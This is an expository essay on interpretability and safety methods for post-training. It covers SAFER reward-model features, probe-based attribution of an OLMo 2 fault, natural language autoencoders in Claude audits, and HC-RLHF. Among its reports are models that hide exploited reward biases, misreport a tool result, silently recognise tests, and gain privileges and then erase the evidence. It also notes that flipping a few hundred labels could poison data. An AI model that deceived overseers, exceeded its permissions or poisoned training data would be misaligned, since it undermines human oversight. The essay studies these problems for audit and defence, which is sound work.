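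Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the problem mathematically. They treat the reward as a combination of concept scores. If cᵢ(x, y) is the score that a classifier for concept i gives to answer y, the earlier formula for the best RLHF policy becomes, in logarithms,

log π_opt(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x),

where K(x) does not depend on the answer. Every concept in the sum makes answers that show it more likely, including concepts that nobody meant to reward. The formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which length, neatness and accuracy rarely are.

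Prasad and colleagues used probes to supply a reward. Probes and sparse autoencoders can also help researchers find out what an existing reward model or dataset rewards.

### Finding the safety features of a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two public safety datasets, starting from Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. They trained it first on general text and then on the safety data, where they used only the activations at the last token of each sentence.

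For each feature i, the team added up its activity on all the chosen answers (hᵢ⁺) and on all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and computed

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C).

C is the average total activity of a feature, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With C = 100, a feature with activity 300 on chosen answers and 100 on rejected ones scores 0.4, while a feature with activity 3 on chosen answers and 0 on rejected ones scores 0.03.

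Many features that separate the two sides have nothing to do with safety, so the team showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the texts that activated the top-scoring features and asked it to rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features rated 5, and counted those with positive sᵢ as safe and those with negative sᵢ as unsafe. To score each comparison, they took the per-token activity of safe features minus that of unsafe features in the chosen answer, then subtracted the same quantity for the rejected answer.

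To test the scores, the team altered the data and trained new reward models on it. They either flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, which should damage safety, or removed the lowest-scoring ones, which should improve it. As baselines, they altered comparisons chosen at random or by the gap between the two answers' rewards. The table shows results on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

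| Change to the data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip 5% by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Flip 5% by SAFER score | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove 4% by SAFER score | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

The label-flipping results are convincing evidence that feature scores picked out comparisons that mattered a great deal for safety and hardly at all for general chat. Flipping only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the comparisons directly, flipping 5% left safety at 91.9 and lowered chat to 76.8, so the features provided information that the language model's reading of the text did not.

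Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method. A hospital that buys preference data from a contractor would not notice 500 flipped labels by checking a general quality score.

The evidence that the method can clean data is weaker. The gains are below two points, and 4% was the best of five removal rates. The paper also gives two safety scores for the larger model with 8% removed, 95.95 in one table and 94.83 in another, a gap of more than half the gain.

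The method may also remove the wrong comparisons. In one example, a user asks how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use. The chosen answer helps and the rejected one refuses, and the pair scores −3.94 on a feature for refusing illegal requests. The label is defensible, and comparisons like this teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals. For the same reason, the hospital would want to keep a comparison in which the rejected answer refuses to say how many paracetamol tablets are too many.

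The team also multiplied one feature's activity by five, which raised the reward of the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 chat comparisons. This shows that the reward model uses that feature. But the team did not train a chat model with any of these reward models, so the effect on the answers users would see is unknown.

### Tracing a fault in OLMo 2 to its training data

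The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 2 models with the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO, so outsiders can change the data and repeat the training. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used this release to study a fault that nobody had planted. The 7-billion-parameter model refuses many harmful requests, but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire's own article on the study, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model never wrote the message when asked plainly, but did so 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". The pre-DPO checkpoint refused both versions.

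That is an extreme example. GPT-5-mini judged 7.63% of answers harmful across 120 prompts of this kind from real conversations, with 100 answers to each prompt. The format instructions are still worrying because ordinary users routinely write them, and a safety test that uses only requests without them would miss the fault.

The preference data consists of 378,341 pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The best answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions may prefer a harmful answer of under 50 words to a refusal. This could explain some of the bad labels, but the study does not test it.

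To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri first collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model, and only with a format instruction, gave a harmful answer. They ran a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt through the checkpoint from before DPO, and subtracted the average activations in layer 20. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe vector v. Each training pair then gets the score

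score = cos(v, a(y_w) − a(y_l)),

where a is the average activation over an answer, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. A high score means that the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the harmful answers differ from the harmless ones. As a check, they added 2v to the activations of the earlier checkpoint. Its harmful answers rose from 0 to 29% on requests with a format instruction and hardly changed on plain ones.

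They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked the data with LESS, which estimates each pair's influence from loss gradients, and with GPT-5-mini, which judged how toxic the two answers were. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining; with the original data, it was 7.63%.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 30,000 | Cost of ranking |
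|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 | – |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 | $500 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 | $30 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced them by 78%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers by 35%, perhaps because wrong labels weaken everything the model learns from DPO. Swapping the labels of the probe's top pairs therefore led to 67% fewer harmful answers than swapping those of random pairs.

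The random removals also give a rough idea of the noise. Removing a few per cent of the data at random should make little difference, yet the rate varied between 6.67 and 8.18%. The published error bars account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. I therefore trust the finding that the probe identifies harmful pairs, but not the exact order of the three methods. With only 3,000 pairs removed, both alternatives did better than the probe.

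The $30 cost excludes building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 3.2 million answers to 8,000 candidate prompts and had GPT-5-mini rate them. The language-model judge in the table rated about 757,000 answers for $500. At the same price per answer, preparing the probe would have cost about $2,100. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so the probe is still cheaper than LESS. For a single fault, however, running a judge directly on the dataset could be cheaper than either.

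Removing the 30,000 pairs did not harm the model's math performance. Swapping their labels lowered its score on school math problems from 72.5 to 68.2, but swapping labels at random lowered it to 68.5, so the loss comes from swapping in general. Refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and to 11.2% after swapping, with a standard error of about two points. This may be because the probe responds to compliance and refusal in general as much as to harm. One of the five highest-ranked pairs rewards a poem that mocks a public figure's looks, and one of the five lowest-ranked pairs rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

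Removing every pair that involved at least one of four selected source models, out of twenty, reduced harmful answers the most. The best method of selecting the four lowered the rate to 1.17%. However, the only baseline listed is the original data, with no comparison to removing four random models. That control matters here too, because removing four models would discard more than a third of the pairs if all twenty contributed equally.

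This kind of probe requires someone to have already noticed the fault. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for, by clustering prompts and training pairs whose activation differences point the same way. The clusters showed bolder formatting, longer replies to greetings and more compliance with harmful requests. The paper presents clustering as the way the fault was found, but Goodfire's article says the researchers first noticed it through the distinctive format of certain prompts in a public collection of conversations. The article does not claim that clustering alone would have found the fault.

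### Describing a dataset before training on it

Bhalla and colleagues try to predict what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and about 260,000 comparisons from Dolci, a newer open dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the pre-DPO model. A single feature can be as narrow as bold type in one kind of document, so they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

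Their global analysis sorts the comparisons into groups by the content of both answers, ignoring which answer won. For each group and each feature cluster, it measures how much more often the features appear in chosen answers than in rejected ones. It then subtracts the same measure for the rest of the data:

Δ = (average difference inside the group) − (average difference outside it).

The subtraction is needed because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The team kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data.

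A second analysis groups the comparisons by prompt. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless requests for advice, a difference that an overall count of refusals would hide. In both analyses, GPT-5-mini describes each cluster, and people can browse the underlying examples.

To test the predictions, the team ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's answers changed. The global predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-specific ones for 58%. The lower figure matters more to a hospital, whose worst risks may lie in rare questions such as doses for infants. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci and the same kind of autoencoder features as the prediction, so both the test and the prediction could miss a change that the autoencoder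 does not represent.

External tests also supported some predictions. The global analysis found comparisons in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. The prompt-specific analysis found that Dolci rewards both flattering people who have speculative theories of physics and adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects. The team inspected such links in the model's answers and found that almost all were invented.

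### Changing what the model learns

Once developers know about an unwanted concept, they can remove the examples that teach it. Bhalla and colleagues also describe three ways of keeping the examples while making the concept less rewarding. Developers can ask for the concept in the training prompt and leave that request out later, so that the model can attribute the concept to the prompt. They can add the concept's direction to the activations during training. Or they can subtract a concept score from the reward, which is called reward shaping. For DPO, the paper writes the correction for prompting and for activations as

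L = −E[log σ(βΔ_θ + λΔA)].

Here Δ_θ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, ΔA measures how much more the concept favours the chosen answer than the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. When training starts, Δ_θ is zero, and each comparison's effect on the model is weighted by 1 − σ(λΔA). If the concept is flattery, a comparison between two equally flattering answers has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when flattery favours the chosen answer and λΔA = 2, and rises to 0.88 when it favours the rejected answer and λΔA = −2. The model therefore learns most from cases where the clinician preferred the less flattering answer.

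The team tested the methods first on formatting, which a program can count exactly. Reward shaping and removing individual tokens worked best. But an attempt to reduce one habit, such as bold type, usually reduced others too, such as emojis and tables. Using autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but reduced formatting less overall. This spillover is harmless for emojis, but it would be a problem if reducing flattery also made the hospital's model less kind to frightened patients.

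For harmful requests, reward shaping gave the most consistent improvement across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted concept during training, gave no consistent benefit. One version of the activation method added the refusal direction while training on chosen answers. That direction then had less influence on the model's refusals, which matters for later testing. Adding it to the rejected answers instead worked better and kept the direction more usable.

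The methods did worst on the narrow behaviours that the prompt-specific analysis had found. Of the four that the team tried to reduce, only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Flattery about physics was hard to separate from flattery in general, which the model already showed before DPO. Making the correction stronger eventually lowered general accuracy without reducing flattery much below its earlier level.

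### Do models learn whatever separates the labels?

A feature can separate chosen from rejected answers without the model learning it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a related gap between the content of training data and its effect. The study sampled 3,000 examples from OLMo's fine-tuning data and compared their topics with the directions its monitoring method found in the model. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the data but matched none of these directions. Mathematics made up between 4.84% and 7.74% of the data but only 1.5% of the directions. The method may have missed some directions, but the result is a reason not to assume that the topics in the data show what the model learned.

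Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference comparisons that matched patterns for questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. They attribute the result to other comparisons that strengthened fiction writing in general, including the kind the model had already learned from those stories. If so, a developer who inspects only the preference data can remove every suspicious example and still strengthen the behaviour.

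Retraining on altered data is the best available test of what a set of examples teaches, especially when researchers compare the result with that of altering the same number of random examples. But it only shows the effect of the whole set, so thousands of the 30,000 pairs that the OLMo probe selected may not contribute to that effect. It also doesn't show that a feature's description is correct.

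A probe can detect a reward signal without revealing what the model learned from it. The earlier study *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced the term "learned feedback pattern" for activation patterns that arise in RLHF and improve a model's performance on the training task. Its probes distinguished positively from negatively rewarded text with at least 99.8% accuracy. A probe might do this even on a model that had learned nothing from the feedback, since toxic and harmless texts differ anyway. Predictions of the size of the reward attached to individual words had a rank correlation of only 0.02 to 0.09 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

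Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe autoencoder features and decide which were relevant to the training task. They checked these labels by setting the features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These results modestly support the labels as a group but provide little evidence about any single description. They also warn that autoencoders can learn features that are not present in the model's activations, in which case even a good description may not refer to anything the model uses.

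SAFER shows that a feature's label can mislead even when a language model and people agree on it. GPT-4o and human raters gave more than 80% of 500 random features the same safety rating. But the rating instructions gave the top score to both "unsafe content or refusal", so this agreement does not show which of the two a feature represents. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the method counts it as safe because it is more active in the chosen answers. Conversely, the method counts feature 11702 as unsafe, but both GPT-4o and the human annotators described it as text about avoiding harm.

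One possible explanation is that refusals often mention the harm the user asked for, while people sometimes reject responses that lecture about safety when the question was harmless. The confusion need not affect the ranking of comparisons, because the sign of a feature comes from the data. It matters more to an auditor who reads the description and concludes that the reward model rewards harmful content.

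A description is easier to trust if it predicts something new. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues in which GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron, then uses it to predict the neuron's activity on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For the hospital's data, people could write new pairs of answers that differ only in the supposed concept, such as a warning with and without a lecture. If a feature called "harmful content" responds more strongly to the version with the lecture, its name is wrong.

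## Reading a fine-tuned model's activations in plain language before release

People or language models have to guess what a sparse-autoencoder feature represents, and the SAFER features show how such guesses can mislead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips that step and turns an activation directly into a written explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic has used NLAs to examine new models before release, when the company can still correct a fault or hold the model back.

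### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs explaining it. The reconstructor tries to compute the original activation from this text alone. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so we can't check the explanation directly, but we can easily measure how far the reconstruction is from the original.

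The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model that ends at the layer the activations come from. A learned linear step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus L divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets it down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

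Without further training, copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a token. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that led to closer reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept training on the new explanations. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

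This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some explanations became garbled while the FVE rose. To test whether the finished NLAs used a hidden code, the team shuffled the points in each explanation, paraphrased them and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

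### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss most fully, the user writes in English, in a conversation that involves suicide and mentions vodka, and Claude replies in Russian, which could be dangerous for someone in crisis who cannot read it.

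The team read the NLA's explanations at successive points in the transcript. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. References to Russian appeared before the word "vodka", the most obvious possible cause, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

They then examined five transcripts in which Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations consistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer, well before Claude began writing in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

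Because the signal was so persistent and often began before any plausible cue, the team suspected that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such data lowers its loss by guessing the original language from faint traces in the translation. The team later found training examples with this mismatch.

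That is good support for the hypothesis, though a stronger test is to remove the suspect examples and train again, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. It is also unclear how much the NLA was needed, since a developer who sees English prompts answered in Russian could search the training data for such pairs without reading any activations. The explanations added a reason for the choice of language, and that reason pointed towards translated prompts.

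### Confirming an explanation by other means

Another case from the audit of Opus 4.6 concerned honesty. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and later used that stored answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude misreported the tool's result, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

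To check this, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's 492 did. This confirms the account of the arithmetic, but the conclusion about deception has weaker support because it depends on where certain words appeared in the explanations.

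Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, take the difference Δ, and change the model's activation to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation already mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. The vector might also have done no more than promote the word "mouse".

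A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, odd answers were more common than with a random vector. The edit added no odd numbers to the explanation, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using.

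### How much the explanations add to simpler methods

In five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, explanations became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

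They also tried the NLA on a model with a planted fault. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was a bias against advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

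Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a bias it had already seen to the underlying cause. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

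When the agent had only the pretraining data, a simple search often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit. The NLA did help when the agent also had the fine-tuning data, where it did most of its searching.

The researchers also had prior knowledge that an auditor of an unknown fault would lack. Earlier work had found a relevant feature just before the model's midpoint, so they trained the NLA on a layer there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the common cause.

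At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. Suppose the hospital estimates a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and an audit would find the fault 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean audit would lower the estimate only to 8.6%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 2%, but all ten would miss a fault that the NLA cannot put into words.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations can bring out knowledge that a model does not report when asked. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen did better from the NLA's explanations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate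 than Qwen. For questions like these, a hospital might do better to give the conversation to a stronger model.

Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues on a different kind of question: whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted this no better than a method that used only the transcript. The hospital has questions of this kind, such as whether the patient would still get the paracetamol warning if she named her cold remedy by its brand.

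The explanations look more useful when a model presents something invented as real. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a record without admitting it. Some explanations from those passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time on transcripts without fabrication. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

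### Good reconstructions with false statements

The main weakness of NLAs is that an explanation can reconstruct an activation well and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text did not mention. Such an error may even improve the reconstruction score, because naming a related source can move the reconstruction closer to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims on the right subject contributed more than unrelated ones, and the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

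Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identifies a more basic problem with the reward, which can be the same for a true explanation and a false one. The best reconstruction under squared error is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation is a single number, explanation A fits only 0, and explanation B fits −1 and 1 equally often. The best reconstruction is then 0 for both. If the activation is 1, only B is true, but A and B earn the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

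A good reconstruction does not require an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Results on two of their tests also got worse after the first 100 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims in explanations against the text. They call the rate of false claims "substantial" and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Chen found that unsupported details increased under the standard training method. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results may be compatible. Neither found that more of the standard training solves the problem.

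*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether explanations can separate true from false accounts. For each of 40 conversations, the researchers compared the true account of an activation with eight rivals. When the rivals described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction its main criticism of the method. An explanation may show which activation it came from without reliably describing what that activation means.

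Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation's accuracy by comparing it with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged, so Bazzani and Mossing limited it to the last 50 steps. The explanations then made more accurate claims about the text, though Opus 4.8 also judged that improvement. Claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor most wants to rely on, did not affect the reward because the judge could not check them.

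Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Anthropic also tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. The hospital could easily catch an explanation that mentions ibuprofen when the patient asked about paracetamol. Checking an explanation that the model considers the total dose safe would require an experiment, such as changing the dose in the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

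### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report the developer's tests and conclusions. A model that recognises one of those tests may behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention that it recognised the test.

To look for such cases in Opus 4.6, the team sampled 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and had a grader search the NLA's explanations of them for signs that the model thought it was being tested. One such explanation was enough to flag the transcript. Explaining every token would have taken too much compute, since the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, this method flagged 16% of transcripts, although Claude never said it suspected a test. It also flagged 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench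 Verified, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Since nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly, the team checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote eleven tests to resemble real requests, it fell or stayed level. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read what Claude had written.

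### What recent system cards conclude

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs, sparse-autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools for its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Opus 4.6 may therefore be more open to misuse in practice than in tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

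NLAs also helped Anthropic interpret misconduct during training. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The transcript already showed these actions. The NLA explanations added evidence of motive by describing the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection, though claims about motive are the hardest to verify. During the training of Opus 4.8, NLAs pointed to reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

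Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places its analysis of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so internal readings serve as a check on how far to trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

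Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2, released in November. That model expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. For the rating, Anthropic drew on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it. But the rating combines several kinds of evidence, so a hospital cannot tell from it how much the interpretability findings counted.

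### What an outsider can check

A hospital that uses Claude over the internet receives text but no activations, so it cannot run an NLA on the model. It can examine the method on other models, because Anthropic has released its training code along with finished NLAs for several open models. Bazzani and Mossing have also released their code.

Some findings about Claude can be made from the transcript alone. If Anthropic published whole transcripts with all the NLA's explanations, anyone could measure how often those explanations were wrong about the text. The paper's case studies contain curated excerpts, which are useful as illustrations but not for measuring an error rate.

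Experiments on behaviour can be harder to repeat. The versions of Opus 4.6 that switched languages were early training checkpoints. The experiment with odd and even numbers used the finished model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it does not seem to replicate through the public interface, because the result is sensitive to small technical details.

Outside organisations test Claude before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most evaluations itself and gave external evaluators different versions of the model, with or without harmlessness training. Access to these versions allows a more thorough test of behaviour, but evaluators need access to activations to check claims about the model's internals.

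A developer could provide some of that access without handing over the weights. The auditor would choose the prompts and tokens, and the developer would run the NLA and return every explanation, including the useless ones. The auditor could include passages it already knew to estimate the rate of false claims about the text. It would still have to trust the developer to run the right model. Whether the law can require such cooperation is a separate question.

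With an open model, the hospital could run the NLA itself. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but did not study this carefully. The hospital could therefore start with a published NLA and test it on its own fine-tuned model, using questions where the hospital already knows what the explanations should mention.

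## Fine-tuning that returns a model only if it passes a statistical safety test

Building a statistical test into fine-tuning can provide a limit on how often a model causes harm. Reading the model's activations can help explain a fault but doesn't provide such a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which ends by testing the model on prompts not used in training. The algorithm returns the model only if it passes, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

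### How the guarantee works

HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model r learns from the first set of comparisons and a cost model C from the second, with higher costs for more harmful answers. Training then looks for the model with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

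E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where the average runs over prompts x and the model's own answers y. A KL limit keeps the model close to its starting point.

Training can only estimate the average cost from a sample. An algorithm that searches for models with low estimated costs tends to find some whose estimates are too low, so a model can meet the limit on the training prompts and break it on new ones.

The remedy comes from the Seldonian framework, a general design for learning algorithms that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. The user writes down a function g that is positive when a model is unsafe, and chooses a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

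Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and alg(D) is whatever the algorithm returns. In HC-RLHF, g = E[C] − τ, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. The result "no solution found" counts as safe by definition. That makes sense if the hospital then keeps the service closed. It makes less sense if the hospital goes back to an earlier model, an option that Chittepu and colleagues mention, because the guarantee does not cover that model.

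HC-RLHF splits the prompts into a training set and a test set and trains a candidate model on the first. The candidate then answers the m test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. With τ = 0, the algorithm returns the candidate only if

U = mean + t · s/√m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For δ = 0.1 and a few hundred prompts, t is about 1.28.

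Suppose the hospital's candidate has a mean cost of −0.5 on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. With 400 prompts, U is about −0.24, and the candidate passes. With 100 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, U is about +0.02, and the algorithm returns nothing. "No solution found" can mean that the model is unsafe or that the test was too small. A model with a true mean of −0.5 would fail about half the time with 100 prompts and about 11% of the time with 400.

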